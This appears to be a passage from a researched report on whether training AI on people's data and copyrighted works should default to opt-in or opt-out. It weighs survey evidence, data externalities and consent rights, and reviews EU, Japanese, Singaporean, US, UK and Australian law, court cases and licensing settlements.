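Self-selection is a serious problem for all these surveys. The share of MIT Press authors open to some form of use could be anywhere from about 8%, if the 5,150 or so who never replied would all refuse, to about 94%, if they would all agree. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey cannot rule them out, and people who answer questions about AI probably hold stronger views than those who don't. More replies do not remove this bias. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that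 13,574 British authors answered a questionnaire from the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, and that about 81% would welcome a collective licence, but these were members who chose to reply to an organisation that collects licence fees.

The bias can also favour permission. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) used a sample of X users recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for payment. People who already sell their answers are probably more willing than most to sell their posts.

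A survey's wording matters as much as its sample. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) tabulates the types of compensation that about 250 artists would consider fair. About 20% would donate their work freely, 22% wanted no payment as long as nobody profited, and only 10% rejected every option on the list. These artists look far more generous than the Australian writers, but their question assumed that training would happen and asked only about compensation. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners were asked whether companies should be able to train on publicly available data without explicit informed consent. That question is about policy, and someone who wants companies to ask first may still be happy for them to use her own posts. Draft2Digital, a self-publishing platform, tried to limit the effects of wording in its survey on paid licensing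 by keeping the tone neutral and leaving out its own views.

Public consultations are a worse guide to p than surveys are. Respondents to the UK government's consultation on copyright and AI chose to take part, and campaigns urge their supporters to write in, so the totals partly reflect how well each side organised. They are more useful for learning why people object, which helps in estimating L.

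People's responses to real offers are better evidence, and Cambridge University Press has collected many. The press asked its authors to sign an addendum letting it license their books to AI companies in return for a 20% royalty on net revenue, and it treated silence as refusal. According to Authors Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), an interview with the press's Ben Denne, it had written to some 17,000 authors by January 2025 and most had opted in. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Generative AI* later put the number consulted at more than 40,000 and again reported that a majority opted in.

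So at least half of these authors would permit this use, while 79% of the Australian writers refused any use. The two groups differ in what they stand to lose. Academics earn little from most books and want readers and citations, and Denne told them that attribution was non-negotiable in any deal. Many of the Australians write for a living. It would be a mistake to apply one profession's p to another.

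Real choices can also give a wrong estimate of p. In a survey by the Australian Society of Authors, some creators said they felt pressure from their publisher to join an AI licensing deal, and counting signatures given under pressure makes the estimate too high. Denne thought that some Cambridge authors had held back only because they had not yet seen what the technology would be used for, in which case the number of signatures understates p.

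A forced-choice test avoids non-response by requiring people to answer, with no option preselected. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) describes something close to one in Switzerland, where residents asked a chatbot about upcoming ballot initiatives and then decided whether to donate their data. Donation rates were high, but participants who also had a dashboard of detailed settings used it to restrict what the researchers could do. A yes-or-no question would have counted those people as giving unrestricted permission. The chatbot was also a non-commercial project in a country with high trust in institutions, and the researchers concluded that the public benefit influenced people more than the screen design did. A forced-choice test run by a university will therefore overestimate how many people would let Meta use their data.

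### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule gives L and G fixed values and counts people one at a time. It also assumes that each person had a preference before anyone set the default. These simplifications matter more for AI training than for many other defaults.

Training is not undone when a licence ends. Denne expected most training licences to run for two to five years, after which the AI company destroys the dataset but keeps the models it has built. Someone who opts out late therefore loses more than someone who opts in late.

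This difference raises L relative to G, but by less than it first seems, because most people who would permit use never find the switch and so stay out for good. When p is very uncertain, the stronger argument for starting with opt-in is that a legislator can correct it later. If nearly everyone turns out to agree, the legislator can change the law and developers can then use the material, whereas material already used under opt-out cannot be retrieved if nearly everyone turns out to object. However, Denne warned that authors who opt in late may find the same licensing opportunities gone.

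**Other people's information.** The illustrator's conversations with her chatbot contain her clients' names, budgets and complaints. Under the rule, her agreement to training is not an error, even though her clients never agreed. Economists call this a data externality, meaning that one person's decision to share data affects others who had no say in it.

In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) model a platform that buys data from users whose characteristics are correlated. They measure "leaked information" about a user by how much the data reduces the average squared error of the platform's estimate of her characteristics. Each unit of this information is worth 1 to the platform, and keeping it private is worth v to the user. Letting the platform learn about a user therefore creates value overall only if her v is below 1.

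In their opening example, User 1 values her privacy at one half (v = 1/2) and sells her data. User 2 may care far more about privacy, but her characteristics closely track User 1's, so the platform already knows nearly everything about her. She therefore sells her own data for close to zero. Her data in turn reveals User 1's information, which lowers User 1's price too, and the platform gets both sets of data for almost nothing.

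The same thing can happen when both users value their privacy more than the platform values the data. Suppose two users have the same v and their data have a correlation of 0.9. By the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues, the platform can profitably buy from both as long as v is below about 2.8, but the trade destroys more value than it creates if v is above 1. The platform would pay less for both users' data than for one user's alone. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem. Closing the data market altogether would raise total welfare if the data of people who care a lot about privacy are sufficiently correlated with the data of people who don't.

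This changes how to read low opt-out rates and low prices. Someone who leaves her data in may value her privacy highly but have concluded, correctly, that others have already given it away. Harm to others also adds a term to the decision rule. In the first worked case, opt-out puts 980 people in the dataset and opt-in puts in 30, a difference of 950. If each person's inclusion does harm e to others, opt-in does better when 380L + 950e exceeds 570G. If L and G are equal, the better default switches from opt-out to opt-in once e exceeds a fifth of L.

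Under an opt-in rule, the 30 who agree still reveal things about the people who did not. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest having a third party remove whatever the data reveals about anyone other than the person sharing it, though that would be hard with ordinary conversation. Their model concerns a platform that makes predictions about individuals, so it fits chat logs, contacts and group photographs much better than it fits drawings, which reveal little about anyone else.

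People who change a default differ from those who leave it in place, so opt-in and opt-out rules each exclude particular kinds of material. Common Crawl, the largest source of web data for AI developers, skips pages that its crawler is not allowed to fetch. Lawenda expects professionally managed sites to opt out more often than ordinary ones, because opting out takes resources. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* (2025) notes that blocking has risen most among the highest-quality sites. An opt-out rule may therefore exclude more newspapers than amateur pages.

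Opt-in also leaves gaps in work with several owners. Cambridge requires every contracted author of a book to agree, and Denne said that a sizeable number of books were stuck because some co-authors had opted in and others had not. If each author independently has a 70% chance of agreeing, the press can license 70% of books with one author but only 34% of books with three. Hutiri and colleagues note that a song may need the agreement of several singers, a songwriter, a producer and the owner of a sample. Collaborative work would be scarce in an opt-in dataset even if nearly everyone were willing.

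These gaps make G vary from person to person. A developer with ten million similar drawings loses almost nothing by going without one more, but it loses much more if it lacks text by someone who writes in a language with few pages online. Hutiri and colleagues add that a work's value to people has no direct connection with its value for training a model, so a famous back catalogue might contribute little.

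**Defaults can shape people's privacy preferences.** *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues gave people in a shopping mall one of two gift cards, then offered to swap it for the other. One was worth $10 and anonymous. The other was worth $12, but its purchases would be linked to the holder's name. Of the people who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the tracked card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

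A researcher would estimate p at 48% from the first group and 90% from the second. If few people change the default, opt-in does better when L is above 0.9G on the first estimate and above 9.3G on the second. Estimating p under either default therefore gives evidence for keeping that default.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the experiment as the cleanest demonstration that people do not make stable, informed and rational decisions about their data, but the results allow a milder reading. If the two groups were alike, about 10% of people would pay for anonymity even when they started without it, 48% would sell it even when they started with it, and the remaining 42% would keep whichever card they received. More than half therefore had a preference that did not depend on the default. The rest had little at stake, at least at a price of $2, so the error from either default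 is probably small for them. To avoid building the current default into the estimate of p, a researcher should ask people who have no starting position, as Johnson and Goldstein did with the third group in their organ donation experiment.

### When it is better to have no default

Active choice avoids both kinds of error if people answer accurately, but everyone has to spend time answering. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examines a large American financial firm that introduced active choice by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had to state on a form within 30 days whether they wanted to join the firm's 401(k) pension plan. The form came in a packet with others that the law required, and only 5% of employees failed to return it. The firm then moved to a telephone system, under which employees had to call if they wanted to join. It made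 the change for administrative convenience and did not expect enrolment to suffer.

Carroll and colleagues compared people hired in the first seven months of 1997, who had to choose whether to enrol, with people hired in the same months of 1998, who had to opt in. Three months after hiring, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher in the 1997 group. On average, that group immediately picked the savings rate that employees under the opt-in system took up to thirty months to reach. The firm also made the plan more attractive when it switched to opt-in, so the comparison probably understates the effect of requiring a choice.

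The researchers then built a model of when each design is best. Each worker has an ideal savings rate, and the further the default is from it, the more the worker loses in every period. Switching takes time, and some weeks are busier than others, so it can be sensible to wait for a quiet one. But some workers give too much weight to today's inconvenience and keep putting off the decision. Workers whose ideal rate is close to the default lose little, and those whose ideal rate is very far from it switch at once. The greatest losses can fall on people in between, who would gain from switching but not by enough to stop putting it off.

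In the model, if people want similar things and rarely procrastinate, the best default is the middle of the range. If they want different things and procrastinate only a little, a default towards one end is better, because it gives people at the other end a strong reason to act quickly. If they procrastinate a lot, the best policy is to make them choose, even when their wishes differ only slightly. This last result depends on people knowing better than the planner what suits them. Carroll and colleagues thought people did know better about how much to save, but not about which funds to invest in, so they recommended a default for the funds.

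Although a yes-or-no choice about AI training has no middle option, the model can still help predict whom a default will misclassify. If people fail to opt out because they procrastinate, those with the strongest objections will still opt out, and those wrongly included will be people with milder objections. The average L among people wrongly included would then be lower than a survey of all objectors suggests. If people instead don't know about the setting, as is true of many chatbot users, the average won't be lower, because those who object most are as likely as anyone to be in the data.

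Reminders may not help people who already know about a choice. Carroll and colleagues looked at 1,503 employees who had not joined their pension plan and had received a survey about their savings. In the next four months, 3.3% of those who answered the survey joined the plan, compared with 3.7% of those who did not answer. But participation rose by 10 to 25 percentage points when employers sent a card with a contribution rate and a fund already filled in, which the employee only had to sign and post. A company that wants to reduce errors under either default should therefore simplify the procedure before it sends more reminders.

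The decision rule can include active choice by adding c, the burden on one person of reading and answering the question, which comes to 1,000c for 1,000 people. In the first worked case, where opinion is divided, active choice beats opt-out if c is less than 0.38L, and a question that takes a minute easily meets that condition. In the second, where 90% would refuse, active choice beats opt-in only if c is less than about 0.1G. Interrupting 1,000 people to find 95 more who don't mind is hardly worthwhile unless each of those 95 is valuable to the developer.

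Asking people to choose works for AI only under two conditions. First, the company must have an opportunity to ask. A chatbot company can ask at sign-up, but nobody can ask an illustrator when a crawler copies her website. Second, people must understand what they are choosing. They know whether they would mind a stranger reading their messages, so in that respect deciding whether to allow training is like choosing a savings rate. They know much less about whether a model might repeat what they wrote, which makes that part of the decision more like choosing a fund.

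### Setting the default against the better-informed party

The rule so far treats a_in and a_out as fixed, but the default itself changes who has a reason to raise them. The law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner developed this idea for contract law in 1989. Most default terms in contracts copy what the parties would probably have agreed on had they discussed the matter. Ayres and Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to reveal what it knows to avoid the term. They called this a penalty default. For instance, a carrier that delivers late normally does not have to pay for unusual losses that the sender never mentioned. A sender with a lot to lose therefore has a reason to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

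An AI developer knows what it will collect, what it will train and how long it will keep the data, but the illustrator does not. Under opt-out, the developer gains if she never finds out, so it has no reason to explain and some reason to make the opt-out setting hard to find. Under opt-in, it gains nothing by staying silent. Cambridge had concluded that its old contracts probably already allowed AI licensing, and could have gone ahead without telling anyone. Because it chose opt-in, it had to write to thousands of authors, answer their questions and offer a royalty. In the decision rule, that effort raises a_in. If a_in reached 60% in the first worked case, wrongful exclusions would fall from 570 to 240, fewer than the 380 wrongful inclusions under opt-out.

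In a related argument, Brookings says an opt-in rule would force technology companies to build systems for obtaining and respecting consent. It cites the American Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which led YouTube to create Content ID, its tool for detecting copyrighted material. The example shows that legal duties can produce good tools, but it does not support opt-in in particular, because the Act normally requires platforms to remove material only after the rightsholder complains.

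A penalty default works only if the party it penalizes finds speaking up worth the trouble. Cambridge had a contract with each author, and its managing director, Mandy Hill, still called the process a "huge extra investment" in The Bookseller's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment writes to 20k authors*. Denne said contacting every contributor to a book with many contributors would be impossible, so the editor decides for all of them. A developer that crawls billions of pages has no contract with anyone and often cannot tell who owns what. It may respond to opt-in by skipping the small sites and signing deals with a few large publishers. The penalty would then produce wrongful exclusions, and the illustrator would get no explanation.

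The illustrator also knows things the developer doesn't, including whether she owns a drawing and whether she minds its use. A supporter of opt-out can use Ayres and Gertner's reasoning here, because adding one line to her website takes her less effort than it would take every developer to find and ask her. But that argument holds only if she knows that developers are collecting her work and that they will obey the line. Until developers disclose both, they hold the information that matters most, so the penalty default should fall on them.

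### Consent as a right

Many creators would reject this way of deciding because some people's willingness to share their work does not justify using the work of others. In the first worked case, someone who thinks the two errors equally bad would choose opt-out because the 570 willing people outnumber the 380 unwilling ones. Developers would then use the work of 380 people who do not want them to. Similarly, if 900 of the 1,000 cyclists in a town would happily lend their bicycles, a company still may not take all 1,000 and give back those whose owners complain.

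On this view, consent is a right, and benefits to other people don't override it. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such rights side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to achieve any good result. Brookings applies the idea to copyright, holding that creators have ultimate authority over how others use their work and that opt-out reverses how copyright works. The view also explains why many people feel that the two errors are different in kind. Including a person in the dataset against her will wrongs her, while leaving her out denies her an opportunity that nobody owed her. One MIT Press author wanted their work "to be part of the written legacy with or without my name attached", but even that author could hardly claim a right to have companies train on it.

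The main reply is that calling consent a right doesn't settle how far the right extends. Copyright has never given owners control over every use. Critics can quote a novel without asking, and American fair use covers some other copying. People disagree about whether the owner's control extends to training, and legislatures draw such boundaries partly by looking at the losses each would cause. Search engines are an awkward case for the view that copying always needs permission first. For three decades their crawlers have copied pages unless the site refused, and Brookings describes that arrangement as an exchange that helped keep the web open, because publishers received visitors in return. If an opt-out was acceptable for search, the objection to AI training must rest at least partly on the terms of the exchange, which a comparison of losses can take into account.

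The reply is much stronger for published text than for a face, a voice or a private conversation. The public has long had some claim to read, quote and learn from what people publish, but no comparable claim on someone's messages or likeness. For messages and likenesses, a high p among other users is a poor reason to override a person who would refuse.

Even where the reply succeeds, a statute that lets a developer copy the illustrator's drawings unless she objects limits her right without her consent. A government that chooses opt-out therefore has to justify the restriction, including to the people whose rights it limits, and can't honestly cite a low opt-out rate as proof that they agreed.

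## Copyrighted works: which default the law sets for AI training

The illustrator's drawings start out under an opt-in rule. She owns the copyright in each one as soon as she makes it, without registering anything, and only she may authorise copies. EU law counts temporary and partial copies as copying. If a company asks to print one of her drawings on a mug and she never replies, the company may not print it.

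Training an AI model also begins with copying, because the developer has to download the drawings, store them and convert them into a form the training software can process. Under the ordinary rule, each copy would need her permission, so the default for training depends on whether an exception to copyright covers the copies. Some exceptions let the owner object, which turns opt-in into opt-out. Under the others, the developer may copy the work even if the owner objects.

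### The European Union's two exceptions

The EU created one exception of each kind in its 2019 copyright directive. Both cover text and data mining (TDM), which the directive defines as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Both also require lawful access, so neither lets a developer bypass a paywall.

Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations, libraries and museums mine works for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out or enforce a contract term that forbids this mining. Article 4 lets anyone copy works for mining, including for commercial purposes, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. It does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for works online.

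LAION, a German non-profit association, falls somewhere between the two. In 2021 it built a dataset of 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a picture's web address with a description. Anyone may download the dataset for free to train image generators. To check that the descriptions were accurate, LAION downloaded the pictures and had software compare each one with its description. One was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke on a stock agency's website, and Kneschke sued.

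The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under Germany's version of the research exception. It held that publishing a dataset free of charge is a non-commercial purpose, however others use it (translated in Pesch, *The case of LAION*, 2025). Hamburg's appeal court agreed in December 2025. Commercial companies could use the dataset, but none had a decisive influence over LAION, according to the court's press release (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025).

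A company could apparently get around the opt-out by using a dataset from a non-profit, which may copy works that the company may not. LAION's dataset limits this because it contains only the addresses of pictures. A company that trains on it must download each picture, and any reservation applies to that copy. A non-profit also could not simply publish the pictures, because the exception covers copying but not distribution to the public.

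### Whether the exception covers the training itself

The directive is older than ChatGPT, and lawyers disagree about whether analysing works for patterns includes building a model that can write or draw. Kneschke's case does not settle this, because the appeal court reasoned that comparing a picture with its description already counts as mining, so it did not matter whether later training also counts.

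In November 2025 a Munich court held that the exception does not cover training a model. GEMA, a German collecting society for music, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, and that the exception permits analysis but not storage. OpenAI's appeal is pending. *AI and Copyright* (2026), a survey of German cases by the law firm Morgan Lewis, concludes more generally that the exception covers making datasets but not training. One regional court's ruling about lyrics that the models had memorised is weak support for such a general conclusion.

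The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the question before it but may not answer it. Like Company, a Hungarian firm that runs free news portals, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini. Its example was Gemini's summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. The summary added local critics and a pool with exact dimensions, neither of which appeared in the article (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Like Company also alleged that Google had trained its models on the portals' articles.

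Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He thinks that Article 4 as a rule permits training on protected works unless the owner has opted out. Yet he advised the judges not to answer the training questions, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on these articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is all that the publishers' right in this case covers. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he adds that his views on such hypothetical matters are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate.

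Even so, the opinion addresses the main legal argument against applying Article 4 to generative AI. Under the three-step test, every exception in EU copyright law must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), a post on the IPKat copyright blog, argues that no exception could cover all AI training and still pass this test. Such a broad exception would no longer be limited to special cases, and a service that produces songs can compete with the songs it was trained on. Szpunar applied each step and found that none required a narrower reading of Article 4.

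Szpunar gave fuller advice on chatbots that fetch a page to answer a question. The provider may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets round a paywall or another effective block, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone is free to repeat the facts. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly agree to this use. If the judges follow him on every point, AI companies will be able to train on an article unless its publisher objects, but they will need the publisher's permission for a chatbot to retell it closely.

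### What makes a reservation valid

Kneschke lost even though the stock agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". The Hamburg appeal court accepted that the agency could reserve rights for the photographer, but held that the wording was not machine-readable. In its view, software must be able to interpret a reservation, not just load the text, so that an automated process leaves the work out.

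The regional court had leaned the other way in 2024, suggesting that ordinary prose might be machine-readable now that language models can understand it. The two courts do not necessarily contradict each other, because the appeal court asked what software could do in the second half of 2021, when LAION made its copy, and found that Kneschke had not shown that software could interpret the agency's terms then. Open Future, a digital policy organisation, doubts in *LAION Round 2* (2025) that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025.

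Courts elsewhere have differed on what counts as a valid reservation. In *DPG Media v HowardsHome* (2024), Dutch news publishers sued a media-monitoring service that had collected their articles. Their websites disallowed certain AI companies' crawlers by name, but not the one HowardsHome used. The Amsterdam District Court said that the directive requires no particular technical standard, but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process the reservation. The publishers' reservation did not meet that test. In October 2025 a Danish court accepted a housing website's ban on scraping, which was written on a public policy page. The law firm Garrigues points out that if each country judges this differently, the EU no longer has one opt-out rule.

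Szpunar's approach would bring the two lines closer together. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he named robots.txt, a website's file of instructions for crawlers, as a common way to object. He added that a clause in the terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Developers would then have to honour more reservations as their software improved. They may struggle to know which clauses it should have been able to interpret in a given year.

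A careful owner can reserve rights in both code and words. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that people cannot read a reservation written only in code, and that crawlers may miss one written only in words. The illustrator could add a line to robots.txt and a sentence to her terms of use. Neither affects copies made before she added it.

Intermediaries set many reservations by default, so it also matters who may object. The Hamburg appeal court counted the agency's reservation as Kneschke's because he had engaged the agency to sell his pictures. A web host such as Shoptet has a weaker position, because its customers hire it to run a shop and most have never discussed copyright with it. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of academics, called for the EU to clarify who may opt out, and when and where they must do so.

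Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including using state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect reservations. A recital, the explanatory part of the law, extends this to models trained outside the EU, to stop developers from avoiding the opt-out by training abroad. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, which Szpunar offers as an answer to owners who ask how they could check. The European Commission enforces these duties, so the illustrator cannot do so herself, and a summary that lists large sources would probably not mention her website.

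Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) previewed the hearing that morning, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the ruling date. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the court's own announcement, gives the appeal court's two grounds for deciding in LAION's favour. If the judges uphold the research exception, they could dismiss the appeal without deciding what "machine-readable" means.

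### Countries where objecting has no effect

Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has allowed anyone to use a work for data analysis, or for any other purpose that does not involve enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The rationale is that copyright protects the value people get from reading a novel or looking at a picture, and statistical analysis involves neither. Owners cannot opt out. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. The Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. In 2024 guidance, the agency added that a developer cannot rely on the exception if one purpose of the training is to reproduce the creative expression in particular works.

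Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including by commercial developers. The developer needs lawful access and may not use the copies for anything else. Contract terms that try to exclude the exception are void, so a Singaporean illustrator could not prevent this copying by writing "no AI training" in her terms of use. She could still put her drawings behind a login or a paywall and choose whom to admit, but that would probably make it harder for clients to find her.

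These laws offer no opt-out, so in the decision rule for choosing a default, the share of objectors who manage to opt out is zero. Anyone who objects has their work included in the data unless they withdraw it from public view. This is easier to defend if L, the loss from one wrongful inclusion, is small, as Japan's legislators assumed when they reasoned that analysis does not harm the ordinary market for a work.

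### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no specific exception for data mining. Courts apply fair use, a defence in which they weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Whether the owner refused permission is not one of the four factors.

In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had not made fair use of Westlaw's summaries of legal points when it used them to train a competing legal search tool. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed on 29 September 2026. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted works is fair use remains open.

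Two federal judges in California ruled on the training of generative models in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use because it turned them into something very different, and that Anthropic could also scan print books it had bought. He held that fair use did not cover downloading millions of pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library. Days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but only because they had presented too little evidence of harm. He wrote that training on protected works without permission would often be illegal.

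They disagree about what counts as harm. Chhabria thought a model could flood the market with competing books, and that this might defeat fair use even if no new book copied an old one. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well produces competitors. Both judges refused to count the licence fees authors could have charged for training, since owners would be entitled to those fees only if training needed permission. Bibas did count a potential market for training data. If other courts follow Bibas, every licence an AI company signs will make it a little harder for the next company to claim fair use.

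### Reversals in the United Kingdom and Australia

Britain's text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies works there to train a commercial product needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed, as its preferred option, an exception with an opt-out for rightsholders, similar to the EU's. More than 11,500 people and organisations responded. In its progress statement of December 2025, the government reported that 88% of those who used the online questionnaire wanted the law to require licences in every case, while 3% backed the preferred option. Because people choose whether to respond to a consultation, the 88% does not measure what British rightsholders as a whole want.

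On 18 March 2026 the government said in a full report on copyright and AI that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option. It has not chosen another. Phelan petitioned Parliament for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they train on (*Protect creators' rights*). The government replied in August that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident that the changes were workable. In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the parliamentary committee on culture, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

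Britain's opt-in rule has a large gap, because developers can avoid asking permission by training their models in another country. Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was itself an illegal copy, and Getty obtained permission to appeal on that point.

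Australia has moved in the opposite direction. Its Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, raised the idea of a copyright exception for text and data mining in August 2025, and Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled it out that October. A year later the government was considering an opt-out. Unless Parliament changes the law, copying works in Australia to train a commercial model still needs permission.

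| Place and use | If the owner says nothing | If the owner objects |
|---|---|---|
| EU, scientific research | Lawful | Still lawful |
| EU, commercial training | Lawful, on Szpunar's reading | Unlawful if the reservation is valid |
| Japan | Lawful unless it unreasonably prejudices the owner | The same |
| Singapore | Lawful with lawful access | The same |
| United States | Depends on fair use | The same |
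| United Kingdom, commercial training | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Australia, commercial training | Unlawful | Unlawful |

### What economists disagree about

Supporters of opt-out usually begin with the cost of licensing. A developer that wanted permission for all 5.85 billion pictures behind LAION's dataset would have to find their owners. At one dollar per picture, the search would cost $5.85 billion before any owner received a fee, and small companies and non-profits would drop out first. The real cost would be lower because many pictures share an owner, but most web pages do not identify an owner.

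Biga (2026) builds on this argument in *The Battle for Data*, a brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. Meta, which trains its models on copyrighted works and has defended that practice in court, paid for the research. Biga considers the EU's opt-out a workable compromise, though it gives up some of the economic growth that an exception without an opt-out could bring. In Biga's view, every rule divides gains between AI companies and rightsholders, and none gives both sides the most they could have. Biga also notes that rightsholders can be protected after the training stage, because they can still sue over what a model produces. Euroconsumers (2026), a consumer organisation, likewise urged the European Commission not to narrow the mining exceptions for generative AI.

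The European Parliament commissioned two studies that start from the position of creators. In *Generative AI and Copyright* (July 2025), Nicola Lucchi argues that the mining exceptions do not fit the way developers train generative models, and calls for a harmonised opt-out, more transparency and fair licensing. In *The Economics of Copyright and AI*, Christian Peukert argues for a statutory licence, which would let developers train without asking but require them to pay. Developers would avoid the cost of finding each owner beforehand, but owners would lose the right to refuse.

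Some evidence supports Biga's warning that strict rules would leave some countries without models that understand their own culture. Norway's National Library and several universities trained Norwegian language models with and without copyrighted material and published the results in 2024. Books and newspapers improved the models overall, but fiction may have made them slightly worse on the benchmarks used. So in a small language, the loss from one wrongful exclusion (G) may be considerable for a newspaper archive and close to zero for a novel.

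English has far more text that anyone may use. In 2025 researchers released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed English text. The seven-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so the project shows that permission-based training can produce a useful model, but not that it could produce a leading one.

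Defaults also influence what people create and publish later. Peukert and colleagues studied Unsplash, a free photography site that released part of its collection as a dataset for AI in 2020. Photographers whose pictures were in the dataset left the site at a higher-than-usual rate, and those who stayed uploaded much less. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. An opt-out rule could therefore give developers more existing work but less new work, although leaving one website is much easier for photographers than leaving the web.

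An opt-out can protect a small creator's work without bringing her any income. If a newspaper group refuses training, the developer may want its archive badly enough to make an offer. If an illustrator refuses, the developer loses only a few hundred drawings among billions and has no reason to pay her.

Even large publishers may have less bargaining power than the law assumes. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with Google, but no competition authority has found that they can. A publisher that needs visitors from Google Search may hesitate to refuse Google anything.

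### Opt-out settlements and collective licences

American class actions can also set a default. A few people sue on behalf of a whole class, and a settlement binds every member who has not opted out. The authors and publishers who sued Google for scanning books without permission tried to use such a settlement to create a new market. Their revised agreement would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected, but Google would have needed the owners' permission to display books still in print. Owners would have received 63% of the revenue.

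Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011, when Google had already scanned more than 12 million books. Chin thought it wrong to make owners come forward to protect their rights when the company had copied their works without asking, and suggested that an opt-in version would answer many of the objections. The parties never agreed on one. In 2013 Chin held that scanning the books and showing short extracts in search results was fair use. Google kept the search service, but the public never got access to the full out-of-print books. The opt-out settlement would have let Google use some works against their owners' wishes, but its failure also kept many books unavailable whose owners would not have minded.

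Anthropic's settlement with authors was also opt-out. After Alsup's ruling on pirated books, the company agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion for roughly 480,000 titles, or about $3,000 each, and to destroy the pirated files. The Rio Times reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It released Anthropic from claims over past conduct but gave it no licence for future training. Payment was opt-in and required a claim, so owners who did nothing received no money and still lost the right to sue over these books.

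Extended collective licensing would give copyright owners both an opt-out and a right to payment. A collecting society that represents many authors or artists negotiates a licence, and the law extends it to owners who never joined. These non-members have the same right to payment as members and may withdraw their works. The Nordic countries have used the method for decades, and Norway's National Library puts books online under such a licence. Article 12 of the 2019 directive lets any EU country adopt it if the society is sufficiently representative, publicises the licence and lets owners withdraw easily at any time.

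In 2012, France let a collecting society license digital editions of out-of-print books unless the author objected within six months. In *Soulier and Doke* (2016), the CJEU ruled that authors can consent implicitly, but only if someone has actually told each of them about the planned use and how to stop it. Article 4 avoids that requirement because it is an exception to copyright and does not rely on consent.

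Spain's culture ministry drafted a decree in late 2024 to allow collective licences for AI training, but withdrew it in January 2025 after artists objected to collecting societies licensing their work by default. Payments under such licences may also be tiny. If developers paid $100 million for 5.85 billion pictures, an illustrator with 500 of them would be due about $8.50, less the society's costs. Book authors in the Anthropic case got thousands of dollars per title because the company faced heavy damages for piracy, so those payments are weak evidence of what one book adds to a model.

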